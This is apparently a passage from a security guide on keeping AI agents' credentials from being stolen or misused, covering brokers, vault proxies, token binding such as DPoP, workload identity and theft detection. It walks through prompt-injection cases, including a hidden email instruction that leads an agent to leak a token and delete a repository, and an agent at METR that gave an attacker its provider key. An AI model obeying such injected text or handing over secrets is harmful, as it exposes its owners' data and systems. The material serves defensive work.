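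Narrow permissions can stop an attacker from using one compromised account to take over another identity. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker, Storm-2949, who had taken over employees' accounts and tried to add a credential to a service principal, but lacked the necessary permission. This protected the service principal, but the attacker continued the attack by tricking their way into three more employees' accounts.

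The wholesaler would therefore have to check what its GitHub token can be used to change, as well as which repositories it can open. If the token allows changes to the instructions for the company's build system, a thief can make that system print its secrets. Limiting the token to one repository would not help if the company builds its ordering app from that repository.

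## How can an agent work without holding the credential?

A credential broker keeps the secret outside the agent's process and adds it to the agent's requests, so a thief who searches the agent's environment variables, settings files and transcripts finds no working credential. It protects less against an attacker who controls the agent, because they can still send requests through the broker without having the secret.

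### One request through a broker

Suppose the bicycle wholesaler moves its GitHub token from the office agent's environment to a broker that runs under a separate user account. The agent now needs to create an issue about the double charge.

1. The agent names the connection, "GitHub", and describes the request, including the repository, the title and the text.
2. The broker checks which program is asking, whether that program may use the GitHub connection, and whether the request is going to GitHub's own address.
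3. The broker adds the token to the authorization header and sends the request.
4. GitHub validates the token, creates the issue and replies.
5. The broker passes the reply to the agent, ideally after removing any copy of the token.

For the second step, the broker has to recognize the agent, but giving the agent another secret for this would partly recreate the problem. A broker on the same computer can use the operating system to identify the calling process. For larger systems, *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIRE, a program that checks details such as a process's user ID and container image before issuing it an identity. Another program on the machine then can't simply request the agent's credentials. A malicious package inside the agent's own process would still pass these checks.

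### What current products do

Anthropic runs customers' agents in a service called Managed Agents. At first, it kept credentials in the same container where it ran the code Claude wrote. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection only had to convince Claude to read its own environment to steal them. Anthropic considered tokens with narrower permissions, but these would have relied on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. Instead, it moved the tokens to where code running in the container couldn't reach them.

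When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy outside the sandbox now gets the matching credential from a vault and makes the call. For Git, the service builds the repository's token into the connection when it sets up the sandbox, so the agent can upload code without handling the token. Git often stores connection details like this token in a file inside the project, and Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the service keeps the agent's code from reading the token there.

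Other services put a placeholder in the sandbox. An environment variable has the usual name, but its value is a meaningless string, which a proxy replaces with the real secret when a request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends limiting each secret to named hosts. Customers can also restrict the replacement to request headers, which is safer because agents often build the request body from the material they are working on. By default, the proxy replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

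OpenAI offers vaults that work in much the same way. One list of hosts sets where the sandbox may connect, and another sets where the proxy may send the secret. When a customer rotates a credential, Anthropic updates it in running sessions, while an existing OpenAI sandbox keeps the old secret until the customer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the service that issued it, so a copy that leaked earlier would still work.

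Some secrets remain readable inside the agent's environment. OpenAI warns that if an MCP server runs there as a local program, code in the environment can read the server's credentials. A customer who hosts the environment must also give it a key for connecting to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, the agent's code can read this key too, but the key can only be used to connect environments.

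Users can also run the proxy themselves. Docker keeps the real secret in the operating system's password store and gives the sandbox only a placeholder, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. OpenClaw has a similar proxy, but its *Shared secret store and egress proxy* says the proxy is off by default. The proxy covers only commands that OpenClaw's own gateway runs, and any value the user has stored as "agent-readable" is still handed over in plain text.

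*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from March 2026, found no standard practice for protecting agents' credentials. Several vendors now use placeholders, but their rules and defaults still differ.

### When a placeholder isn't enough

A proxy can replace a placeholder with the real secret only if the program would normally send the secret in its request. Programs that call Amazon's cloud use the secret key to compute a signature over the request, and they send the signature instead of the key. Amazon then checks the signature. If the program has only a placeholder, it computes a wrong signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace.

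A proxy can let an agent work without the real keys by signing its requests again. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a sandbox whose programs sign requests with fake keys. The proxy then replaces each signature with a valid one made with the real keys. It sometimes has to hold the whole request in memory, with a limit of 10 mebibytes, and it can't reproduce the signatures of uploads that a program signs piece by piece. *AWS Security Digest #260* mentions a similar tool that also logs which Amazon permission each request uses.

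Another design gives the agent a real credential that expires after a short time. PyPI's *elhaz* page describes a program that keeps temporary AWS credentials in memory and provides them to other programs over a local connection. An infostealer that copies files would find no AWS keys on the disk. But the agent still receives a working credential, and a prompt injection could make the agent send it to an attacker.

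| Design | Examples | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted vault and proxy | Anthropic, OpenAI | A placeholder | The provider stores many customers' secrets |
| Proxy run by the user | Docker, OpenClaw, NVIDIA | A placeholder or fake key | Malware outside the sandbox may reach the real secret |
| Broker that lends temporary credentials | elhaz | A real credential for a limited time | The agent can leak it before it expires |

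In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a proposed internet standard that expired in September without adoption, Hartman (2026) prefers lending agents temporary credentials over routing their requests through a proxy. A proxy has to handle every request and understand each service's format, and if it fails, all the agents stop working. A broker that issues temporary credentials is involved only once per credential, but it works only with services that support them. Hartman would use a proxy for the other services. The office agent makes a few hundred calls a day and reads strangers' email, so the proxy's extra work is worth accepting to keep the token away from the agent.

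Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, describes an agent that borrows a read-only token for 60 seconds. He argues that an attacker who compromises the agent gets only that token and can't reach the other services. That is true if the attacker just copies the token and leaves, but an attacker who still controls the agent can ask the broker for the next token, and the broker will approve routine requests automatically.

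A reply can also expose a secret, because some services repeat the headers they received, for example in an error message. Docker's proxy masks such copies for one type of secret, including copies in several common encodings, but Docker says it can't guarantee this because a service could split the secret across separate fields. An example in OpenAI's *Shell* documentation sends a test secret to a site that repeats headers and asks the model to report what it sees. Unless OpenAI masks the reply, the model would see the secret.

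A service may also return a new secret after login. Anthropic's proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so a session token that a service returns reaches the sandbox unmasked. The freight carrier's website would cause the same problem, because the browser has to store the session cookie it receives after login.

### A test of one broker

The most detailed test of a commercial broker comes from its maker, Corvic AI. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney and four colleagues at the company describe how a secret spreads in five stages and then test their product, Corvic Security Vault.

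| Stage | What happens | Example at the wholesaler | What a broker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a prompt, file or tool configuration | An employee pastes the GitHub token into the agent's chat | Nobody needs to paste it |
| Propagation | Software copies it into histories, logs, memory and generated code | The token reaches the transcript and a monitoring service | There is no token to copy |
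| Trigger | A prompt injection or a model's mistake leads to disclosure or misuse | A customer's email contains hidden instructions | The agent may still obey them |
| Execution | A token with broad permissions authorizes harmful actions | GitHub accepts a request to delete code | Nothing, unless the broker also restricts actions |
| Persistence | A thief keeps using the token elsewhere | The thief copies the code again a month later | The agent can't leak the token, but any other copy still works |

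On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, and they wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. Each experiment gave the agent's code one connector, a stored connection to one service. One connector was for GitHub and the other was for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

In the GitHub experiment, code without a token requested the logged-in user's identity from GitHub and got a valid answer. The code's own copy of the request had no authorization header, so the vault must have added the credential. Across the two experiments, the researchers looked for secrets in the 20 environment variables and in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and found none. They sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API rejected their requests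 as unauthenticated, so the vault had not sent it a usable key. The internal addresses that give cloud machines their credentials did not respond.

All 16 probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result, but only one tested whether a connector works, and that was GitHub's. The FRED connector failed. The vault had put the key in the authorization header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so FRED refused the request. No secret leaked, but the agent got no data. The researchers reported this failure separately, as evidence that storing a secret safely doesn't ensure that the connection works. A developer who runs into such a failure might be tempted to put the key back in an environment variable.

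The failure also makes the FRED experiment a weaker security test than the GitHub experiment. The secret didn't leak to other sites, but nothing confirmed that the vault had attached it to any request.

The researchers acknowledge that 16 probes can't show how often secrets leak. They didn't repeat the tests to measure variation, and their search for known token formats could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also had a commercial interest in a good result. More importantly, they didn't test redirects, in which a site tells the program to send its request elsewhere, or a permitted destination that an attacker had taken over. In both cases, the secret could still leak even if the vault attached it correctly. OpenClaw checks the destination again after every redirect but warns that its proxy can't stop a permitted site from sending the secret back.

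Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. With a vault, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, for prompt injection hidden in outside material from 25 to 12, and for a connector with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the ranking is plausible because moving a token to a vault doesn't reduce what the token permits.

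### Deleting a repository without the token

Suppose a complaint email contains hidden instructions to send the GitHub token to an outside address and then delete the ordering app's repository, and the office agent follows both.

A compromised agent that reads the environment variable finds only a placeholder. If it tries to send the placeholder to the attacker, the broker checks the address against the token's list of approved destinations. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the broker either refuses the request or forwards the placeholder unchanged, and the attacker doesn't get a usable token.

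The agent then asks the broker to delete the repository. The request comes from the right program and is going to GitHub, so the broker adds the token. If the token's permissions include deletion, GitHub deletes the repository. The attacker never had the token, and GitHub logs an ordinary request from the broker's usual address. This is the confused deputy problem again, and *AI Identity* points out that OAuth doesn't prevent it either.

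*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for agents in healthcare, likewise says that an attacker who compromises an agent can use the proxy but does not get the raw credentials. The proxy therefore also limits the number, destination and size of requests. These limits would not have prevented the deletion of the wholesaler's repository, because a deletion takes one small request to a permitted address.

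### Which controls the broker still needs

The office agent only has to create issues in one repository, so the broker can permit that action and refuse everything else. A web request has a method, such as "post" or "delete", and a path, which here includes the repository's name. NVIDIA's proxy can restrict both. OpenAI's GitHub example allows only two tools, one to search issues and one to read them.

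Method and path don't always identify an action, because GitHub and some other services also accept many operations at a single address and distinguish them by the content of the request. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a local broker that also checks the content against an approved format before it accesses the secret. For logins to remote servers, the broker runs only commands that fit an approved template.

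The CapSeal experiment provides good evidence about theft but only weak evidence about misuse. When prompts asked for a web service's API key, the two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. CapSeal's broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request, far less than the time a model takes to answer. No prompt asking for a forbidden action succeeded on any of the three systems, so the test couldn't show whether CapSeal's restrictions helped. The reported margins of error imply only about 100 trials per test, and the prompts were fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt them.

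The wholesaler should also limit the token's permissions at GitHub, in case the broker's rules contain a mistake. Anyone who gets past the broker still can't delete repositories with the token if it lacks that permission.

Some agents occasionally need to perform dangerous actions, which call for human approval. Hartman proposes three levels: automatic approval for routine requests, a notification to the agent's owner for unusual ones, and a login with a security key for destructive ones. If the owner doesn't respond to a notification within a time limit, five minutes by default, the broker refuses the request. For the office agent, an unusual request at night would have to wait until morning.

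People who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests, enforcing pauses after several approvals in a row, and sometimes making a harmless request look suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. He concedes that technical measures can't fully solve this. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) also proposes having a person approve individual actions and sign limited mandates in advance.

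The human approver needs to see the request exactly as the service will receive it. In Hartman's design, the automatic policy doesn't use the agent's explanation of why it needs access, because an attacker could have written it. But the approver does see that explanation, so a prompt injection could still persuade them to approve the request.

According to OpenClaw, binding a secret to GitHub's address doesn't stop the agent from sending other information elsewhere, so its proxy has a second, optional list that limits destinations for ordinary traffic. A program can bypass this list by ignoring the proxy's settings and opening its own connection, although any placeholder it sends is still useless. A firewall outside the sandbox would be harder to avoid.

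Even with all these controls, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could copy the customer list into a new issue. The broker would allow this if its rules don't restrict the issue's text, and the attacker could then read the list if the repository is public. To prevent this, the wholesaler would have to block the agent's access to the customer database while it reads complaints, or have an employee check each issue before it is posted.

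An agent must also have no way around the broker, such as an old token in a forgotten .env file. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a simple setup for programmers in which GitHub's command-line tool runs outside the agent's sandbox, and commands inside the sandbox can't open the file that contains the tool's token. Hartman recommends comparing each service's log with the broker's, because a call that appears only in the service's log must have bypassed the broker.

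### Does a broker create a better target?

A broker brings a company's secrets together, which gives attackers a reason to go after it. Jin and colleagues call their own broker "a high-value target". Hartman lists 11 threats to his design and rates only compromise of the broker as critical.

Concentrating credentials in a broker is a real risk. The LiteLLM gateway is a broker for model keys, and the malware of October 2026 tried to copy the provider keys stored on such gateways. The March attack on LiteLLM, which Hartman uses to show this danger, is a weaker example because its malware collected secrets from any machine that ran the package. That attack shows the danger of leaving credentials scattered across many machines at least as clearly.

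For a small company, a local broker doesn't concentrate the secrets any further, because they are already in one place. The office agent held four credentials in a process that reads strangers' email, and a broker would move them to a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't take instructions from email. This argument is weaker for a hosted vault, which pools the secrets of many customers, as Drift did. A customer has to judge whether the provider's security makes up for the greater attention from attackers.

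Hartman answers the objection by dividing the broker in two. The first part decides on requests but can't read credentials. The second retrieves credentials but acts only on signed decisions from the first, and erases each credential from memory after use. Neither part can alter the log. An intruder in the first part could approve harmful requests but not copy secrets, while an intruder in the second could read each credential during use. Hartman accepts that his preferred design can't prevent this. Erasing credentials limits the loss from a brief intrusion, but an intruder who stays for weeks could collect most of them.

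A local broker's security also depends on the computer it runs on. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights, since an administrator can read the broker's memory. They suggest sealed hardware as a remedy but haven't built it into their prototype. On Linux machines without a password store, Docker saves secrets in a file that any program running as the same user can read. An infostealer outside the sandbox could copy that file as easily as it copies an agent's settings.

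Attackers may also steal the right to use the broker. Anthropic warns that its vaults belong to a whole workspace, not to one user. An attacker who stole any API key for the wholesaler's workspace could therefore reach the company's tools, so the wholesaler would have to guard every such key as carefully as the credentials in the vault.

If a broker fails, the agents that depend on it stop working. Hartman's design issues no credentials when the policy service, the vault or the log is unavailable. He warns that staff under pressure may create undocumented workarounds, and proposes an emergency procedure that needs two people and expires after 30 minutes. A company with many agents could run several brokers, each with only the credentials its own agents need, so that one failure or break-in doesn't affect every agent.

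## How can a stolen credential be made useless?

A broker can keep a credential away from the agent, but a copy still exists somewhere, and a thief may find it. The service that issues the credential can limit what a thief could do with it by making it expire soon, restricting what it permits, or making it valid at only one service. The issuer can also require a private key along with the credential, which can stop a thief who has only the credential from using it at all.

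### Short lives

Suppose the office agent's access token for the customer database lasts one hour, and a thief copies it at a random moment. On average, the token will work for another 30 minutes. Its expiry would cut short an abuse that might otherwise go on for three weeks, but does little against an intrusion like the one Microsoft described, in which an attacker's agent was taking data from a key store after five minutes.

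| Token's lifetime | Average time left | Chance that at least five minutes are left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 99% |

Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services, says access tokens under MCP usually last 15 minutes to an hour. A five-minute intrusion would usually have time to finish before the token expired. Some thieves test a stolen key within ten seconds, so no practical lifetime can prevent the first misuse.

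Not every theft happens at a random moment in a token's life. Malware that stays on the office computer can wait for the next token and copy it while it is new. But a one-hour token in an old commit or transcript has almost certainly expired by the time a stranger finds it. Short lifetimes therefore work best against leaks that thieves discover late. The master key to LiteLLM's agent platform had been public for 136 days when the attacker used it, so even with a 90-day limit it would already have expired.

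Expiry also limits the harm when revocation is slow. Some services check each token with the issuer, so they can reject a revoked token at once. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working there until it expires.

### Refresh tokens and rotation

When an access token expires every 15 minutes, users don't want to log in each time, and they can't do it for an agent that works at night. The agent therefore uses a refresh token to get new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same, sometimes for months, so the access token's short life no longer limits the thief's access.

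Rotation makes each refresh token work only once. When the agent uses it, the authorization server returns a new refresh token along with the new access token and cancels the old one. If a thief has copied the refresh token, two parties now hold a secret that only one of them can use:

- If the thief uses it first, the agent's next attempt presents a token that the server has already cancelled.
- If the agent uses it first, the thief presents the cancelled token.

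In both cases the server detects that the refresh token has been copied. It can't distinguish the thief from the agent, so it also cancels the newest refresh token, and the sales manager has to approve the connection again. If the agent renews its access token every hour and the thief uses the refresh token first, the agent's next renewal would expose the theft about 30 minutes later on average. The thief's last access token may still work until it expires.

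This protection works only if the agent keeps using its token. If the wholesaler has switched the agent off for a holiday or forgotten an old installation, nobody presents the cancelled token and the thief can keep renewing access. Malware that remains on the computer can also copy each new refresh token as it arrives.

The current MCP rules do not require the authorization server to issue a refresh token, and agents' software must not assume that it will get one. The server could therefore withhold refresh tokens from a program that runs only while its user is present.

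### Permissions that grow during a task

OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or writing files. Each token carries certain scopes, and the service should refuse any request outside them. If a stolen token can only create issues, the thief can post nonsense in the wholesaler's repository but can't copy the ordering app.

Under the latest version of the MCP rules, dated July 28, 2026, an agent starts with few permissions and asks for more as it needs them (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). It first contacts an MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and should name the required scopes, which the agent's software then requests from the authorization server. If a later step needs another permission, the MCP server refuses again and names the missing scope. The software then requests a new token that combines the old scopes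 with the new one, so that the agent doesn't lose a permission in the middle of its work.

The combined token makes a theft later in the day more damaging. Suppose the office agent starts the morning only reading orders, then issues one refund at eleven. If it keeps the combined token all day, a thief who copies the token at five can issue refunds too. The wholesaler could avoid this by having the agent discard the combined token after the refund.

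The rules also have a fallback that can produce broad tokens. If the server's refusal doesn't list any scopes, the software requests every scope in the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but a developer who publishes all the server's scopes there would give every connecting agent a token that covers all of them.

### One intended recipient

An agent that uses many services has to send tokens to all of them, including any that are dishonest. *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, gives the example of a customer who searches for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that looks legitimate.

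An MCP server tells the agent's software which authorization server to use, so a malicious travel server could name a real company's authorization server. The customer would see that company's genuine login page and approve access. The agent's software would then send the new token to the travel server, whose owner could use it at the real company.

Resource indicators, defined in the standard RFC 8707, prevent a token meant for one MCP server from being used at another service. When requesting a token, the agent's software must state the address of the MCP server that will receive it. The authorization server records this address in the token as its audience, or intended recipient. If the MCP server's owner presents the token to another service, that service rejects it because the address is wrong.

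According to Auth0 (2025), which sells login software, MCP began to require resource indicators in June 2025. The current version also requires MCP servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them. WorkOS, which also sells login software, wrote in September 2026 that developers still widely omit both the indicator and the server's check, but it gave no figures.

The requirement also has a gap, because the agent must send the indicator even if the authorization server doesn't support it, and according to the Model Context Protocol, the benefit depends on that support. WorkOS describes support as mandatory for authorization servers, which is stricter than the protocol's current text.

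Restricting each token to one server would have reduced the potential damage at Smithery, where an intruder could have recorded the traffic to thousands of MCP servers. A stolen token would have worked only on the server it was meant for. But this restriction would not have protected the web search key that GitGuardian saw in its test, because that was an ordinary API key.

### A record of who acts for whom

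An MCP server must not forward the agent's token to the service behind it, so it needs a second token. One way to get it is token exchange (RFC 8693), in which the MCP server sends the agent's token to an authorization server and asks for one that works at that service, if possible with fewer permissions.

The new token can name both the person whose rights it carries and the program acting for that person. When the office agent looks up a customer, the token that reaches the database could name the sales manager as the user and the agent as the actor. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the next token can name the second agent as the current actor and list the first as an earlier one. The database should decide whether to allow the request based on the user and the current actor, and use earlier actors only for the log.

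Naming the actor is optional in a token exchange. Without the name, the token looks as if the sales manager herself were using it, and the log doesn't show that an agent was involved. Listing every actor doesn't make a token harder to steal, and whoever copies it appears in the log as the sales manager's agent, unless using the token also requires a key.

### Binding a token to a private key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) adds that requirement to OAuth tokens. It uses a key pair, two matching numbers of which one is private and the other public. A program signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but the public key can't be used to create one. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard also called RFC 9449, describe these steps:

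1. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It requests an access token and attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and that it has signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token tied to the public key. The token usually contains the key's fingerprint, a short value computed from the key.
4. For every request to a service, the software signs a new proof. The proof states the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token.
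5. The service checks the token and the proof together, and refuses the request if they don't match.

The standard lists 12 checks for a proof. The service verifies the signature, checks that the method and address in the proof match the request, and rejects a proof that is too old. It then confirms that the proof was made for this token and that the token is tied to the key that signed the proof. Some of the other checks catch programming mistakes, such as including the private key in the proof.

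Suppose a thief finds the office agent's database token in a saved transcript. If the thief sends the token without a proof, the service rejects the request. If the thief creates a new key pair and signs a proof with it, the signature is valid, but the service still rejects the request because the key doesn't match the fingerprint in the token. An old proof from the same transcript fails because it has expired.

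A thief who intercepts a token with a fresh proof could still repeat that one request for a short while, unless the service keeps a record of the unique numbers it has already received. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its content, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to keep the content intact.

Fett and colleagues consider DPoP a more robust defense against a dishonest service than naming the recipient in the token, which they call "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". A service that receives a bound token can't use it at another service because it doesn't have the agent's private key. But if the other service ignores the key's fingerprint in the token, it will accept the stolen token like any other.

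### Certificates and browser sessions

Certificate binding, defined in RFC 8705, ties a token to the encrypted connection instead of to a signed message. When the agent's software opens the connection, it presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains the certificate's fingerprint, and the service checks that this matches the certificate presented.

This protects the whole request, including its content, and the software doesn't have to sign each request. It suits servers inside a company that already get certificates automatically. Fett and colleagues note that browsers handle such certificates poorly, which is one reason for developing DPoP. Many services are also behind an intermediary that ends the encrypted connection and then has to pass on the certificate's details.

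Neither method covers the freight carrier's website, where the agent uses a session cookie. Google has developed device-bound sessions for its Chrome browser to protect such cookies. The browser creates a key pair at login and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, if there is one. The website issues cookies that last only a few minutes. To get the next cookie, the browser has to sign a message from the site with the private key.

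| Method | What it protects | When the key is needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | OAuth tokens | For every request | Each service has to add the checks |
| Certificate binding | OAuth tokens | For every new connection | Poor support in browsers; intermediaries |
| Device-bound session | Browser cookies | For each new cookie | Each website has to adopt it |

A device-bound session is weaker than DPoP in one respect, because a copied cookie still works on its own for the few minutes until it expires. But device-bound sessions would ruin most of the trade in old session cookies, because a buyer who loaded a week-old cookie into another browser couldn't renew it.

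### Malware on the same machine

WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) claims in its subtitle that DPoP-bound tokens make token theft "a non-event", which is true only if the thief doesn't also get the private key. If the agent's software saves the key in the same folder as the token, an infostealer can copy both and sign valid proofs on another computer.

A request to Amazon Web Services (AWS) carries a signature instead of the secret key, so a recorded request doesn't reveal the key. Signing doesn't protect the stored key, however, and AWS keys are among the secrets thieves look for most often because developers keep them in files and environment variables.

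A security chip, or a browser feature that never releases a private key, prevents malware from copying the key. The malware can still use the chip or browser to sign requests for as long as it runs on the machine. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem with malicious code in a web application and conclude that DPoP most likely can't stop it. However, the attacker can misuse the key only through the infected machine, so the owner can end the misuse by cleaning the computer or switching it off.

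Malicious code can also sign proofs in advance with future dates and send them to the thief along with the token. A service can prevent this by sending a random value that the next proof must include. Without that check, the thief can use the prepared proofs until the access token expires, but not with a later token, because each proof is tied to one token.

Binding therefore works well when a token leaks through a log, a transcript or a public repository, because the private key should not appear there. It works less well against an intruder on the machine where the agent runs. A hosted service like Drift would store the private keys as well as the tokens, so an intruder who controlled its servers might be able to use both. Binding also does not prevent a prompt injection from making the agent misuse its own token.

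### Programs without a stored secret

All these methods still require the agent to start with a secret, such as a private key or a password for the authorization server. A workload is a running program or a group of programs that do one job. With workload identity, the platform that runs the workload confirms the workload's identity, so nobody has to install a secret first.

Suppose the wholesaler moves its agent to a cloud platform. The platform started the agent, so it can identify the agent and its owner. When the agent needs access to a service, it requests a short-lived, signed statement of its identity from the platform. It sends this statement to the service's authorization server, which accepts the platform's signature and returns a short-lived access token. Anthropic's replacement for fixed keys, announced in June 2026, works this way.

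Keeping secrets out of files prevents developers from committing them, but malicious code inside an agent can request an identity statement while the agent runs, just as the agent can. Zenity Labs' attack on Amazon's AgentCore made an agent request its temporary credentials from the platform. Someone who controls the platform can also obtain valid identities, as the second LiteLLM attacker did with the system that issued publishing tokens.

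Cloud platforms have given programs temporary credentials for years, and AWS notes that this removed the need to write long-lived ones into code. These credentials usually identify a role, a set of permissions that several programs may share. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, this sharing means that a break-in at one program puts the whole system at risk.

### Identities for individual agents

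In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* contrasts this with agents that work with an employee's permissions. At the wholesaler, GitHub attributes the agent's changes to the programmer who created its token, but if the agent had its own identity, they would appear under the agent's name.

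AWS bases each agent's identity on information from the service that runs it. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that companies can use these identities in their access rules even when several agents share one role. An agent can identify itself to services outside AWS with a signed token or a certificate that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs.

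The token lasts at most one hour. The certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to one hour. With the default setting, a thief who copied a certificate and its private key at a random moment would have an average of six hours to use them, which is ample time for most of the intrusions described so far. With the one-hour setting, the average would be 30 minutes.

The preview covers agents that run on AgentCore or Amazon's Kubernetes service, but not agents on an engineer's laptop. For those, *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company can at least record when an agent is using the engineer's access. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex put a session number in the environment variables of the tools they start. Steele's program reads that number and has the company's login service add it to the token, and AWS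 then writes the number to its log.

This helps with honest agents, which Steele notes don't try to hide. Malware on the laptop could leave out the session number and appear in the log as the engineer, so an entry without a number doesn't prove that a person acted.

Microsoft's comparable product, Entra Agent ID, gives agents identities in the directory where a company manages its employees' accounts. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The resulting guidance would not oblige anyone to stop using fixed keys.

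Websites need a different kind of identification, because they often don't know the agent's owner. Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing, lets a website check a signature on an agent's requests. Biometric Update points out that this verifies who provides the agent, but not whether a user authorized the action. The freight carrier could learn which company makes the wholesaler's agent, but not whether the wholesaler wanted the booking.

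### Letting the company approve connections

The Vercel breach depended on a connection that one employee had approved without the company's involvement. With cross-app access, Auth0 explains, the company's administrators decide in advance which agents may connect to which applications, so employees no longer approve each connection.

An employee first logs in to the agent through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. When the agent needs the customer database, it gives the identity provider proof of that login and receives a grant, a signed statement that it may act for the employee in that database. This step uses token exchange, according to pkg.go.dev's *oauthex* (2026), the documentation of a programming library for MCP. If company policy permits the connection, the agent sends the grant to the database's authorization server and receives an access token.

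Administrators can then see the connections and stop new grants from one place. They can't see a connection that bypasses the identity provider, so a company would also have to block employees from approving outside products in the usual way. The resulting access token is still a bearer token unless the service binds it to a key.

Cross-app access is an official but optional extension of the Model Context Protocol. It is never active by default, and the agent's software has to support it explicitly. The OAuth standard behind it is still a draft.

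### Why services still issue static keys

The DPoP standard dates from 2023, but MCP has not adopted it. Model Context Protocol (2026) updated its roadmap on November 16 and still lists finalizing the DPoP specification as a goal. It also postponed the next version of the protocol from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and warned that planned items could slip. A proposal for workload identity has been open since December 2025, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026). Neither DPoP nor workload identity is on the project's list of accepted and final proposals.

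The MCP maintainers say in their roadmap that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". In Skverer's 2025 survey, static credentials were also far more common than OAuth. Neither source shows how many services check for a private key. The number of credentials is also growing. ITPro cites a survey by the training organization SANS in which 76% of organizations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to programs.

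Static keys remain popular partly because they are easy to use. A developer copies one from a settings page and the program works a minute later. OAuth requires an authorization server, a registered application, a login page and code to renew tokens. DPoP also requires storing a private key and signing every request. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* argues that MCP spread because early developers could write a script and start a server without any authorization.

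OAuth also fits poorly with the many agents that run on servers while their users are away. MCP's authorization assumes that a person approves access in a browser, as the MCP project acknowledged in August. Another MCP extension lets programs sign in on their own behalf, but it too is optional. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* says the July version leaves agent identity and delegation outside the specification, so each company has to arrange them itself. Tigera sells security software for this kind of work, but the roadmap describes the same gap.

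AWS's Credential Broker, in preview since November 29, 2026, gives agents short-lived OAuth tokens for outside services such as Salesforce. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that the broker also supplies API keys, presumably because some older services accept nothing else. A thief who steals one of these keys from an agent can use it for as long as the service allows.

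A customer can make only some of these changes itself. The wholesaler can give its GitHub token an expiry date, limit it to one repository, and set Salesforce to expire an unused refresh token. It can also replace its fixed Anthropic key if it moves the agent to a platform that can confirm the agent's identity. But only the freight carrier can bind the session cookie to the wholesaler's computer.

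## How is a theft noticed, and what must be done next?

Most services still accept credentials that work for anyone who has a copy, so some thefts will succeed. How much the owner loses then depends on how soon they notice the theft and how thoroughly they clean up after it.

### Why theft is quiet

A thief with a working credential doesn't set off the alarms that guessing passwords would. According to Help Net Security, the resulting traffic looks like normal application traffic.

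Agents also have no steady routine that would make a theft stand out. The bicycle wholesaler's agent may call its model 200 times on a quiet day and 2,000 times after a faulty update to the ordering app. A thief who adds 300 calls a day stays within that range.

The service's records may not show who made a change either, because they often give only the owner's name. If a strange change appears on GitHub, the wholesaler has to find out whether the programmer, the agent or a thief made it.

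### Three weeks at METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, took weeks to notice a theft in March 2026, even though it has more security expertise than most organizations. It published an account of the theft in August (METR, 2026).

One of its researchers was running agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon, and controlled them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the dashboard was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model from plain-language requests), and when its login check stopped working, it let everyone in. The dashboard gave no warning, and the machine stayed open for several days.

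METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of new website certificates for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its model provider key and got it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine, which would have let them back in after someone fixed the login.

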